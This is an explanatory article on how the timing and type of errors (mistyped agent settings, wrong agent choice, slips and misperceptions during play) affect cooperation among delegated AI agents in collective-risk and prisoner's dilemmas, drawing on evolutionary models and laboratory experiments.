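# How the timing and type of error change cooperation among delegated AI agents

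## Delegation, repeated dilemmas and the kinds of error

People and organisations now use AI agents to act for them in dealings that repeat, such as dividing a budget, sharing computing capacity or negotiating over a common resource (examples from Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*). The person or organisation is the principal, and the AI agent is the delegate. Social scientists have studied principals and their agents for decades, mostly asking how to keep the two aligned when their goals diverge, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers are gradually extending that work to AI. But delegation can also go wrong when their goals are aligned, because someone or something makes a mistake. Some mistakes happen once, when the principal sets up the delegate, while others recur as the delegate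 acts. The question is which mistakes damage cooperation most.

In one example, six people must fill a common fund over ten rounds. Each can pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and the fund needs 120 units, the total if everyone pays 2 every round. One principal wants to pay exactly this fair share, so the right delegate pays 2 every round, whatever the others do.

Suppose the principal configures the delegate through a form with four boxes: what to pay in round one, and what to pay after a round in which the others paid 0, 2 or 4 on average. Every box should contain a 2, but the principal types a 0 in the box for "others paid 2". The delegate and the others all pay 2 in round one, so the delegate pays nothing in round two and continues to pay nothing for as long as the others keep paying 2.

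Now suppose the form is correct, but in round six a fault changes the delegate's payment from 2 to 0. Everyone sees the 0. In round seven the delegate pays 2 again.

Or suppose the form is correct and every payment goes through, but the delegate misreads a partner's payment of 2 as 0. The error doesn't matter if the delegate always pays 2. But a delegate with a conditional rule, such as paying whatever its partner last paid, would reduce its own payment even though its partner had paid 2.

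### Timing and type

The mistyped box is a specification error, a mistake that someone makes once, when choosing, configuring or writing the delegate, and that affects every later move. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to compare such mistakes with wrong moves during play, and distinguishes two forms of specification error. In a program error, one or more of the delegate's settings are wrong. In a delegate error, the principal picks the wrong ready-made agent from a menu, for instance one that copies the group when the principal wanted one that always pays 2.

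One type of error during play is the implementation error, a move that differs from the one the strategy called for and that everyone sees as played. It is also called execution error, action noise or "trembling hand", a term that goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten. Formal models usually give each player a fixed probability of doing the opposite of what it intended, as in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies this method to language-model agents in a 30-round game, where each intended move has a 0.1 probability of being flipped.

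A perception error occurs when a player moves as intended but another player misreads the move. In the model of *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019), neither player sees the other's action. Each instead receives a private signal, good or bad, that depends on the other's action but is sometimes wrong.

The players' records of the game can therefore differ. If Ann cooperates but Bob misreads her move as a defection and retaliates in the next round, Ann's record shows an unprovoked defection. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) need four rows to write out such a match, two for both players' moves as the mistaken player recorded them and two for the moves as they really happened. Two rows are enough after an implementation error because both players agree on the moves, even if only the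 player who slipped knows that it was a slip.

The two types of error can also occur at different rates. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), which studies cooperation based on reputation, treats them separately. In its model, an implementation error occurs only when a player means to cooperate but fails, perhaps for lack of resources.

A fixed program with a specification error gives the same wrong answer whenever the same situation comes up. This applies to conditional strategies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes, in the setting of agent design, as deterministic algorithms that each define a kind of player. If the partners keep paying 2, the fund loses nine payments out of ten because of the mistyped 0, and it would lose the same nine if the game were rerun.

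Modellers usually make the simplifying assumption that implementation and perception errors occur independently, with the same small probability on each move. But a language model that misreads one line of a game's history because of the prompt's layout may well misread the next line too. Its perception errors would then be nearly as regular as those caused by a wrong setting.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

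Much of the theory of error concerns a game for two players. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice, and the payoffs (yours first) are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because it averages only 2.5 per round. Boerlijst and colleagues use these payoffs, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same 5, 3 and 0 in its ten-round games for language models.

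Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. But if both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Defecting in the round before then puts no future cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists often avoid this by giving the game a constant probability *w* of continuing after each round, so that it lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, or ten if *w* is 0.9. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the length is fixed, but the agents do not know it.

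Four strategies recur in this literature, and none of them looks back further than one round.

- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- **Generous tit-for-tat** does the same, except that it answers a defection with cooperation some fixed share of the time, one time in three in the version that Boerlijst and colleagues describe.
- **Contrite tit-for-tat** keeps track of which player is in the wrong, and after its own accidental defection it accepts punishment without striking back.
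- **Win-stay, lose-shift**, or Pavlov, repeats its move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0).

Wu and Axelrod (1995) list generosity, contrition and Pavlov as the three approaches to coping with implementation errors, and each returns to cooperation in a different way.

### The collective-risk dilemma

The fund in the opening case comes from a group game called the collective-risk dilemma. The original experiment was about climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes how six people received 40 euros each and together tried to collect 120 euros for a newspaper advertisement about the problem. If they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had kept.

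The standard rules have changed little. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 into the fund, and all of them then see what everyone paid. The target is 120, so a fair share is 20 per player, or 2 per round. Write *x* for one player's total payments, *X* for the group's total, and *p* for the risk. The player's expected payoff is

- 40 − *x*, if *X* is at least 120;
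- (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*), if *X* is below 120.

How much a group can overpay depends on the version of the game. In Terrucha and colleagues' model, the game stops once the fund reaches the target, while in Huynh and colleagues' model, players can keep paying after that.

In the opening case, if all six delegates pay 2 in every round, the fund reaches 120 and each principal keeps 20. With the mistyped box, five delegates pay 20 each and the sixth pays 2, so the fund reaches only 102 and the group misses its target. At a risk of 0.9, each of the five careful principals can then expect 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, and the one who made the typing mistake can expect 0.1 × 38 = 3.8.

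When the form is correct and a single payment is lost in round six, the total is 118. The group still misses the target, and the expected payoffs are 2 for five of the principals and 2.2 for the sixth. The group would have reached the target if any one member had paid 4 instead of 2 in a single round.

In both failures, the principal whose delegate paid least came out ahead. Huynh and colleagues show that within any group, a player who pays less can expect to end with more, except that a group that fails keeps nothing when the loss is certain. Whether the target is worth reaching depends on the risk of loss, *p*. Six players who pay nothing can each expect to keep 40(1 − *p*), while six who pay their fair share each keep 20. These amounts are equal when *p* is 0.5. The expected amount from paying nothing is 4 when *p* is 0.9 and 36 when it is 0.1.

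Terrucha and colleagues describe five strategies for this game, each of which fits in the four boxes of the opening case:

| Strategy | Round one | Others averaged 0 | Others averaged 2 | Others averaged 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always-4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Compensatory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A reciprocal player matches the group, and a compensatory player makes up for it.

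### How strategies spread in an evolutionary model

Some of the evidence on errors comes from evolutionary models, in which "evolution" means that players copy whoever does well. The modeller starts with a population of, say, 100 players, each with a strategy, and calculates each strategy's average payoff over the groups its players might be in. A player picked at random then compares its payoff *a* with another player's payoff *b* and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*b* − *a*))). This is the Fermi function, which *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* also uses, and β sets how strongly payoffs count. At β = 0 the probability of copying is always 0.5; at β = 0.05 a player who earns 2 copies one who earns 20 with probability 0.71. In the model of Terrucha and colleagues, players copy the strategy that the other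 player intended, so typing mistakes are not passed on. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy, which is called a mutation. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears, as *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* explains. The population then spends nearly all its time with a single strategy and occasionally jumps to another. The stationary distribution is the share of time it spends with each strategy in the long run. A value of 0.6 for always-2 would mean that everybody plays always-2 for 60 per cent of the time.

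### Error rates and their units

An error rate of 10 per cent means nothing until one knows what it is 10 per cent of. It can be a probability per launch (the principal picks the wrong agent), per setting (one box on the form is wrong) or per move. For a delegate with four settings in a ten-round game, and errors that are independent of one another, the same 10 per cent gives very different chances that something goes wrong:

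| 10 per cent per | At least one error, one delegate | At least one error, group of six |
|---|---|---|
| launch | 10% | 47% |
| setting | 34% | 92% |
| move | 65% | 99.8% |

Perception errors need a count of their own, because a delegate in a group of six reads five moves for every one it makes.

Even with the unit fixed, the number of errors can differ from the number of wrong moves. Terrucha and colleagues note that, for specification errors, the probability of a mistake at launch can differ from the rate at which the delegate then departs from the intended play. Suppose a principal who wants always-2 picks the reciprocal agent by accident, and the other five players all pay 2 in every round. The reciprocal agent opens with 2 and, because the others average 2, keeps paying 2 through round ten, so none of its moves are wrong. If the principal accidentally picks always-0 instead, all ten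 moves are wrong.

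## A model that compares choosing the wrong agent with making wrong moves

A player can carry out a strategy for the ten-round fund in person or hand it to an agent before the first round. If nobody makes mistakes, the payments are the same either way, and the two are formally equivalent in game theory. Yet in experiments, people often behave differently when they state their whole strategy in advance than when they decide move by move. Terrucha and colleagues examine whether the timing of mistakes could explain this difference. In their model, people who play for themselves can make mistakes in any round, while people who delegate can make them only beforehand, when they choose or configure the agent. Everything else is identical, so any difference in the results must come from the errors.

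### Five strategies and three kinds of mistake

The model pits the five strategies introduced with the collective-risk dilemma against each other. Each strategy has four settings, which are its move in round one and its responses to an average of 0, 2 or 4. Written in that order, always-2 is 2-2-2-2, reciprocal is 2-0-2-4 and compensatory is 2-4-2-0.

The list of agents comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) offered participants essentially the same five agents, labelled only with letters, after seeing people behave similarly when they played for themselves.

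Any of the five can go wrong in three ways, each with probability ε. A player who makes an implementation error, such as playing 0 or 4 when they mean to play always-2, returns to the intended strategy in the next round unless they err again.

As an example of a program error, suppose a principal wants a reciprocal agent, 2-0-2-4, but enters 4 instead of 0 as its response to an average of 0, and so launches 2-4-2-4. As long as the others pay 2 on average, this agent does what its principal wanted. The mistake affects its payments only if the others stop paying, because it then pays 4 in every round instead of nothing.

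A delegate error can stay hidden in the same way. If the principal picks always-2 from the menu by mistake, that agent differs from the intended one only in how it responds to averages of 0 and 4.

Terrucha and colleagues set up three populations of 100 players, one for each kind of mistake. All five strategies compete in each population, and players copy more successful ones with a selection strength β of 0.05. They play in groups of six under the standard rules, with a risk of 0.9. Mistakes make game outcomes partly random, so the researchers calculate payoffs by repeatedly simulating every possible mix of strategies within a group.

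The success rate of a population is a weighted average:

success rate = Σ σᵢ ηᵢ

Here σᵢ is the share of strategy *i* in the stationary distribution, and ηᵢ is the probability that six players who all intend strategy *i* reach the target. For example, if a population spent 90 per cent of its time with a strategy whose groups succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent with always-0, whose groups never succeed, its success rate would be 72 per cent. The average contribution is calculated with the same weights, using a group's total payment instead of ηᵢ.

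Errors can therefore do harm by making groups with fair intentions miss the target, which lowers η, or by helping a strategy such as always-0 spread, which changes σ.

### Success rates

Success is highest when nobody makes errors, and each kind of error lowers it. Implementation errors lower it fastest at first. The population that programs its delegates succeeds more often than the population that plays for itself as long as the error probability is below about 0.16. The population that uses ready-made agents keeps this advantage up to about 0.45. Terrucha and colleagues concentrate on values up to 0.5, reasoning that somebody who errs more often than that may be doing it on purpose.

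Some arithmetic for a single group shows why implementation errors do so much harm at first. Take six people who all intend always-2. Suppose that a wrong payment or setting is as likely to be a 4 as a 0, and that a wrong agent is equally likely to be any of the other four. The group needs everything it intends to pay, so it succeeds only if its overpayments at least make up for its underpayments. Under these assumptions, its approximate chances of reaching 120 are:

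| Error probability | Wrong moves (per move) | Wrong settings (per setting) | Wrong agents (per choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 78% | 93% |
| 0.16 | 56% | 60% | 82% |

The six players make 60 moves between them, so even a 1 per cent error rate per move gives a 45 per cent chance of at least one wrong move. They enter 24 settings, but only 12 matter while the group pays 2 on average: each agent's opening payment and its response to a 2. They choose only six agents, and of the four possible wrong choices, only always-0 makes this group fail, because reciprocal and compensatory agents pay 2 like everyone else and an always-4 agent pays more than is needed.

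The calculation ignores evolution, but it agrees with the simulations for groups with fair intentions. Near the crossing at 0.16, such groups have similar chances of success under program errors and implementation errors. Delegate errors are milder, and success under them levels off at a higher value.

### How always-0 gains ground

In a population without errors, the reciprocal, always-2 and compensatory strategies all pay 2 per round and keep 20 units when they play one another. None of them has an advantage, so the population drifts among the three and spends about a third of its time with each.

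Always-4 does not belong to this trio, although six always-4 players would do equally well together, filling the fund in five rounds and keeping 20 units each. In a group with five always-2 players, however, a single always-4 player has contributed 36 units by the time the fund fills in round nine, while the others have contributed 18 each. The always-4 player keeps 4 units and the others keep 22 each, so they have little reason to copy that player.

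Always-0 has a different weakness, which is that it does badly while it is rare. One such player among five fair ones makes the group miss its target, because the five can raise only 100 units. The always-0 player can then expect 4 units and each partner 2. But most of the population is in other groups, where fair players keep 20, so imitation favours the fair strategies. With these payoffs, always-0 earns more than they do only after it has spread, by luck, to roughly 35 per cent of the population, when few groups are free of it.

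Implementation errors weaken this protection. At an error probability of 0.05, fair groups succeed only 62 per cent of the time, as the table shows, so fair players earn less and always-0 has an advantage once its share reaches a little under 30 per cent. Delegate errors at the same probability hardly weaken the protection, because fair groups still succeed 93 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, but they show why a small chance of error on each move can greatly reduce the success of a strategy that depends on reaching an exact total.

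In the long-run simulations of Terrucha and colleagues, when people play for themselves, always-0's share of the time jumps as soon as errors become possible. It never becomes the most common strategy in this population, but groups playing it contribute almost nothing at low error probabilities, so the jump alone lowers the average contribution. Among delegators, always-0's share rises more slowly but eventually further, overtaking the three fair strategies at an error probability of about 0.18 with program errors and about 0.30 with delegate errors.

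This accounts for most of the crossing at 0.16. With program errors, the lead in success disappears at about the point where always-0 takes over, because the two populations differ little otherwise by then. With ready-made agents, the lead continues after always-0 takes over, from 0.30 to 0.45. The fair strategies are no longer the most common in that range, but when the population adopts one, its groups reach the target more often than they would with wrong moves in every round.

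### Why success and contributions part ways

A population can reach the target more often while paying less into the fund. People who play for themselves pay in less than those who program delegates only when the error probability is below about 0.10, and less than those who choose ready-made agents only when it is below about 0.18. Between 0.10 and 0.16, the population with programmed delegates pays in less on average than people who play for themselves but reaches the target more often. The same is true of the population with ready-made agents between 0.18 and 0.45.

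The reason is that a group's success depends only on whether it reaches 120 units, while its total contribution also reflects how far short it falls. If ten groups each raise 118 units, they contribute 1,180 in total, but all ten fail. If seven groups raise 120 and three raise 100, they contribute only 1,140, but seven succeed.

Implementation errors tend to produce narrow misses. A fair group that makes five errors, three downwards and two upwards, ends at 118. A wrong delegate repeatedly makes the same wrong payment, so the group can miss by a wide margin. Replacing one always-2 agent with an always-0 agent reduces the fund by 20 units. Replacing an always-2 agent with an always-4 agent in another group does not offset this loss, because the game stops when the fund is full, so the surplus is at most 6 units.

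In the simulations, total contributions level off at about 120 in fair groups with implementation errors, but keep falling in fair groups with wrong delegates as errors become more common. At very low error probabilities, the jump in always-0 outweighs this effect, and people who play for themselves contribute the least.

Success is a better measure for the principals than average contributions. A group that raises 118 units faces the same 90 per cent risk as a group that raises nothing, and its members have less left to lose. Average contributions would make implementation errors look harmless in the range where they cause many near misses.

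### When people can choose whether to delegate

In a further version of the model, delegating is part of a player's strategy. Each of the five strategies comes in two forms, one the player carries out in person and one the player hands to a delegate, and all ten compete in the same population. The delegation rate is the share of time the population spends using the delegated forms.

Without errors, it makes no difference whether principals delegate. The population spends 99.9 per cent of the time drifting among the three fair strategies, each of which has a delegated and a non-delegated form. When errors become possible, the delegated fair strategies gain at the expense of the others. Delegation remains in the majority up to an error probability of about 0.09 if principals program their agents, and up to about 0.38 if they choose ready-made ones.

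Both figures are lower than the corresponding limits for success. At an error probability of 0.12, a population in which everyone programs a delegate would succeed more often than one in which everyone plays in person, but a population free to choose would spend most of its time playing in person. This can happen because players copy whatever earns more in the groups they meet, rather than comparing whole populations and picking the one with more successful groups.

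At low error probabilities, a population whose members can choose whether to delegate does slightly worse than one in which everybody delegates. It does better at higher error probabilities, and the gain is largest where the alternative is for everyone to program an agent. Being able to decline helps people if configuring an agent is error-prone.

The model's prediction that ready-made agents become popular conflicts with what participants said in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues. When asked afterwards how they would like to play another time, most preferred to decide for themselves, but those who had configured an agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the menu. The researchers suggest that people trust an agent more when they can adjust it. Players in the model copy others based only on payoffs, so trust does not affect their choices.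 Preferences stated after one game are weak evidence of what a population would settle on after long imitation, but they do suggest that designers who want people to use delegates cannot rely on success rates alone.

### One error probability, three units

The comparison uses the same value of ε for errors per move, per setting and per launch, but people may not be equally unreliable at all three tasks. Working out from a description which of five agents will behave as they want is harder than paying 2 units in a given round.

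In the table above, for six people who intend always-2, a 16 per cent chance of picking the wrong agent does about as much damage as a 1 per cent chance of making a wrong move each time. So delegation could keep its advantage even if people were several times more likely to err when choosing an agent than when making a payment, but not if they were twenty times more likely.

Terrucha and colleagues answer that no experimental evidence supports any particular set of values, so they made the simplest assumption and offer the model as a proof of concept. They also checked how often delegates depart from what their principals intended. Program errors produce a share of wrong moves close to that of implementation errors at the same ε, yet their results in the main comparison look more like those for delegate errors. The advantage of programmed delegates therefore cannot come simply from making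 fewer wrong moves. A delegate with a bad setting makes its wrong moves within one group, whereas separate slips would spoil several groups.

That reply does not cover ready-made agents. With delegate errors, the actual share of wrong moves differs greatly from ε for exactly the three fair strategies that sustain success, because any of them can replace another in a fair group. Part of the reason the limit is as high as 0.45 is that several of the wrong choices are harmless. If most of the alternatives were variants of always-0, the same probability of choosing wrongly would do far more damage.

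### Delegates that never slip and people who never adjust

Once launched, a delegate in the model follows its program perfectly. This is reasonable for an agent that looks up one of four numbers, but less so for a language model that makes a new decision each round. Huynh and colleagues found that one language model often skipped its last payment when its group was exactly one round of fair shares short, which was enough to make otherwise reliable partners fail. The theoretical model has no population of delegates that can both be badly configured and make mistakes during play.

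No one in the model can repair a mistake during the game either, because the principal cannot step in and no strategy checks its own past moves. Terrucha and colleagues say they use the collective-risk dilemma partly because its outcome becomes known only at the end, so interrupting a delegate halfway would make little sense.

But the state of the fund is known well before that. A fair group that has lost one payment, as in the opening case, has 106 units after nine rounds instead of 108. A person can calculate that it is worth paying 4 in the last round, because she then keeps 18 units rather than an expected 2.

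None of the five strategies makes this payment. Even the compensatory one doesn't, because it responds only to what the others paid in the previous round. If one of its five partners misses a payment, their average is 1.6, which is closest to 2, so the compensatory player pays 2 as usual. By the following round, it no longer takes the missing payment into account.

In the model, people who play for themselves therefore lose more to their slips than real people need to. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a smaller group and a lower risk, in which people who could adjust each payment ended closer to the target than delegates with fixed settings.

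The model also leaves out commitment, a possible benefit of delegation. A person may give up on a group after seeing others pay nothing, or be tempted to hold back when the fund is nearly full, while a delegate keeps to the plan. Researchers have proposed that this commitment is why groups of delegates did well in the 2022 experiment, and it would work even if nobody made mistakes. The timing of errors is therefore only one possible explanation. Han and colleagues, who include one of the model's creators, call it "tentative" and ask for experiments that test models of delegation and their assumptions.

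### What the five strategies leave out

Four settings with three possible values each allow 81 programs, but only five of them compete. A program error can launch one of the other 76, though no player intends to play it. The limit is justified because these five cover the behaviour that appeared often enough in experiments, but they are still a simplification. In the ten-round game in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020), only 11 of 72 participants paid 2 in every round. Others reached the same total by paying more in some rounds and less in others.

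The 2024 model cannot represent a strategy that pays late, because none of its four settings depends on the round number or the fund's balance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) allowed for both. Its players had a separate rule for each round, which set a threshold for the balance so far and two payments, one for balances below the threshold and one for balances above it. In simulations with high risk, players who paid a constant fair share soon lost out to players who paid nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second.

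If the fund is empty after five rounds, as in this pattern, six players must each pay 4 units in every remaining round to reach 120, and nobody can make up for a missed payment. A person's mistake in round eight would do as much harm as a delegate's wrong setting for that round. The three fair strategies that give delegation its advantage in the 2024 model might not last if late payers could enter the population.

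It also matters that everyone knows when the game will end. In a model from the 2020 study with the same five strategies, always-2 was stable only when the last round was known. When the end was uncertain, reciprocal players became more important and the population moved in cycles.

Players in the 2024 model copy intentions, so a badly configured agent never spreads. Abou Chakra and Traulsen put errors into the copying itself, and found that groups reached the target less often as these errors became more frequent. The assumption that people copy only intentions is reasonable if they look at a colleague's approach and then set up their own agent. It fits less well if they reuse the colleague's file, because they also copy any fault in it.

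Terrucha and colleagues suggest extending the model with strategies that have longer memories, make up for their own mistakes in the next round, or forgive the mistakes of others. They also suggest adding a fixed point in the game at which players can revise their plans. Correcting one's own mistakes would probably help people who play for themselves more than it would help delegates, because a person who pays 0 by accident knows that she meant to pay 2, while a delegate programmed with a 0 in the wrong box has no record of what its principal wanted and has made no mistake according to its program.

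### Other group sizes and longer games

The thresholds given so far all apply to one set of parameters. The larger the group, the higher the error probability up to which both delegating populations succeed more often than people playing in person. More rounds, more possible payments per round, stronger selection or a larger population bring the error probabilities at which the two populations lose this lead closer together. Under all of these changes, delegation still succeeds more often at low error probabilities, and ready-made agents keep their lead up to higher error probabilities than programmed ones. The majority also still delegates when selection strength changes, although stronger selection makes the switch back to playing in person more abrupt.

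The result for contributions depends much more on the model's parameters. In groups of four, or in games of 25 rounds, the range of error probabilities in which delegators contribute more is too narrow to see on a graph. With more rounds, a larger population or stronger selection, people who play for themselves contribute the most at almost every error probability.

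## Experiments in which people configure an agent and cannot correct it

Unlike the players in the 2024 model, real people can notice a lost payment and pay extra later. Two experiments with the collective-risk dilemma compared people who could do this with people who set up an agent beforehand and had to accept whatever it did. Groups that delegated reached the target more often than groups that played for themselves in the 2022 experiment, but they did no better, and sometimes much worse, in the 2025 one.

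### Groups of six with a high risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, mostly with students, under the standard rules with a 90 per cent risk. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, while others configured their own. Neither group could change the agent once the game began. Those with a ready-made agent watched it play and had up to ten seconds per round to look at the payments. In another treatment, three people played alongside three agents, which the researchers took from successful groups in the configuring treatment.

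| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Six configured agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people, three configured agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Delegates succeeded in 20 of 23 games, and people playing for themselves in 8 of 12. The gap is large but the sample is small, and if delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The pandemic kept the researchers from running more sessions. The 12 groups of people came from their earlier study of timing uncertainty, so participants were not randomly assigned to delegate or play for themselves.

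The agents people chose are better evidence of their intentions. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, compares the choices from the menu with a model of how people play in person. Participants picked always-0 less often than the model predicts, and always-4 and reciprocal more often. In a questionnaire, most said they had wanted to give the group the best chance of success rather than maximise their own earnings.

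Participants who configured an agent chose its opening payment and a threshold for the total that the other five players had paid in the previous round. They then set what the agent would pay when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold. Of the 48 configured agents, about 31 per cent always paid 2, 41 per cent were compensatory, paying more when the others paid less, and only 8 per cent never paid.

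This form allowed a kind of repair that the agents in the 2024 model cannot make. Suppose an agent normally pays 2 but pays 4 whenever the others' total falls below 10. If one partner misses a payment of 2, the total is 8, so the agent pays 4 in the next round and makes up the shortfall. But the principal has to think of this rule before the game starts.

Most participants said they would rather play for themselves another time, but later evidence suggests that earnings matter more than this stated preference implies. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes first results from a follow-up by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, who plan to study 3,200 people in four other games. Participants were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money, and less likely when they had earned more by playing in person.

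The follow-up also found that the good intentions seen in 2022 did not extend to every game. Delegation increased prosocial choices in the dictator game, where one person decides how much to give to another. But it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the related stag hunt and snowdrift games, even though participants had full control over how their agents behaved.

### Groups of four with a lower risk

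The 2025 experiment by Terrucha and colleagues ran online with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each player again started with 40 units, and the group had to contribute 80 units within ten rounds. If it fell short, its members faced a 50 per cent risk of losing what they had left. In some groups, each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round, while in others each could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4. In both versions, some groups played for themselves and others delegated.

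After a comprehension test, people who delegated filled in a table with four parts:

1. The opening payment, which the agent makes in round one.
2. Strategy 1, which lists a payment for each possible average of the other three players' last payments, rounded to the nearest allowed amount.
3. The switch point, a fund balance between 0 and 120 at which the agent changes strategy.
4. Strategy 2, another list of the same kind, which the agent follows from then on.

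That makes eight entries when there are three possible payments and twelve when there are five. A complete plan would need an instruction for every situation that could arise, and Terrucha and colleagues point out that a usable form has to limit the settings.

The switch lets an agent react to the state of the fund, but only once and at a balance that its principal must guess in advance. Suppose three delegates always pay 2 per round, and a fourth principal sets her agent to pay 4 per round until the fund reaches 40, half the target, and nothing afterwards. The fund grows by 10 a round and reaches 40 after round four. It then grows by 6 a round and ends at 76. If she had set the switch at 50, the fund would have ended at exactly 80.

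If she had played in person, she could have started the same way and still saved the group. After nine rounds, she would have seen 70 units in the fund and could have expected 6 more from the others. If she had then paid 4 in the last round, she would have kept 20 units for certain. If she had paid nothing, she would have had 24 units and a 50 per cent chance of losing them, so she would have kept 12 on average.

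### Accurate on average, but scattered

With five possible payments, people who played for themselves reached the target in 91 per cent of games, while about half of the delegating groups did. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.001). With three possible payments, the success rates did not differ significantly. The reported totals imply these figures for the first game:

| Possible payments | Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
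|---|---|---|---|
| Three | People | 22 | 77% |
| Three | Delegates | 27 | about 75% |
| Five | People | 22 | 91% |
| Five | Delegates | 44 | about 50% |

With three possible payments, delegating groups contributed 91.78 units on average, significantly more than people who played for themselves. With five, average contributions did not differ significantly, but far fewer delegating groups reached 80 units, so a lack of generosity does not explain the gap.

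Terrucha and colleagues explain this by distinguishing accuracy from precision. Group totals are accurate if their average is close to the target, and precise if they are close to each other. Totals of 60 and 100 average 80, which is the target, but the group with 60 fails. Groups of people who played for themselves mostly finished very near 80. The totals of delegating groups were spread widely above and below it, so about half of these groups could fall short even when their average was almost exactly on target.

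The researchers found four patterns in what players paid each round. Fair contributors paid about 2 throughout, high contributors paid steadily more, low contributors paid steadily less, and early contributors started above 2 and finished below it. Fair contributors were the most common type everywhere. Early contributors were mainly people playing for themselves, who could pay less once they saw the fund filling. High contributors were mainly delegates, which kept paying at the same rate whether or not the group needed the money. As a result, members of the same delegating group often ended with very unequal amounts.

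Payments were steady even though most agents could respond to their partners. Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated entered the same payment for every situation in both strategies. Within a given group, the other agents mostly encountered the same mid-range averages and made much the same payments each time.

A conditional rule is also a poor substitute for someone who watches the fund. To correct a shortfall, a player needs to know how much is missing and how many rounds are left, but the agents responded to the previous round's average and a single switch point. They could also overcorrect together. Suppose four agents can each pay any whole number from 0 to 4. Each pays 2 unless the others' average rounds to 1, and 4 if it does. If one agent misses a payment, the other three each see an average of 1.33 and pay 4 in the next round, adding 6 extra units to replace the missing 2.

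Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, similarly says in *How Artificial Delegates Can Help Us Act More Socially* (2025), a statement from his university, VUB, that the agents are consistent but struggle with unexpected circumstances and last-minute decisions.

### What correction during a game is worth

These results count against the idea that one-off errors are milder. People who played for themselves had as many chances to make a mistake as their counterparts in the 2024 model, but they could correct their mistakes in each new round, while a principal who had chosen a poor switch point could not change it until the game was over.

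The comparison still mixes the effect of correction with everything else that changes when people delegate, such as planning ahead and not having to react in the moment. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, came closer to isolating the effect of correction. Their participants, students at Purdue University, all wrote if–then rules that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for them. For example, a rule might defect after the other player had defected twice. Participants could write rules of any complexity, had ten minutes to prepare before the first match, and could revise their rules for free between matches. The two treatments differed only in whether changing the rules during a match cost money or was free.

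Cooperation was higher when people could change their rules during a match for free than when changes carried a charge, even though someone with a complete plan would never have needed to pay. In both treatments people started with rules that favoured defection, and more cooperative rules emerged over time only where changes were free. The analysis covers the 74 participants who had answered every question in a quiz on the interface correctly, so confusion about how to write a rule is an unlikely explanation. People may change their rules to fix a mistake, respond to a partner's unexpected behaviour or try out an idea, and the experiment measures only the combined effect of these changes.

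In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players decide each turn whether to act themselves or let an AI delegate act for them. They cannot veto or change the delegate's move, but they can read its reasons and decline to use it on the next turn. A poor choice of delegate therefore binds the player for one turn at a time, rather than for the whole game as in the two fund experiments.

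### Reprogramming between games

After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues had participants play a second one in the same groups. Those who had delegated could fill in the table again. Participants did not expect the second game, so they had no reason to use the first to build a reputation.

With three possible payments, the average total of the delegating groups fell from 91.78 to 79.85, almost exactly the target. This removed their safety margin, and they were still less precise than people playing for themselves. With five possible payments, the delegating groups still succeeded only about half the time. People could see where their group had gone wrong, but each member had to revise an agent without knowing how the other three would revise theirs. If a group finishes 8 units short and each member decides to pay 8 more, the next total is 24 over.

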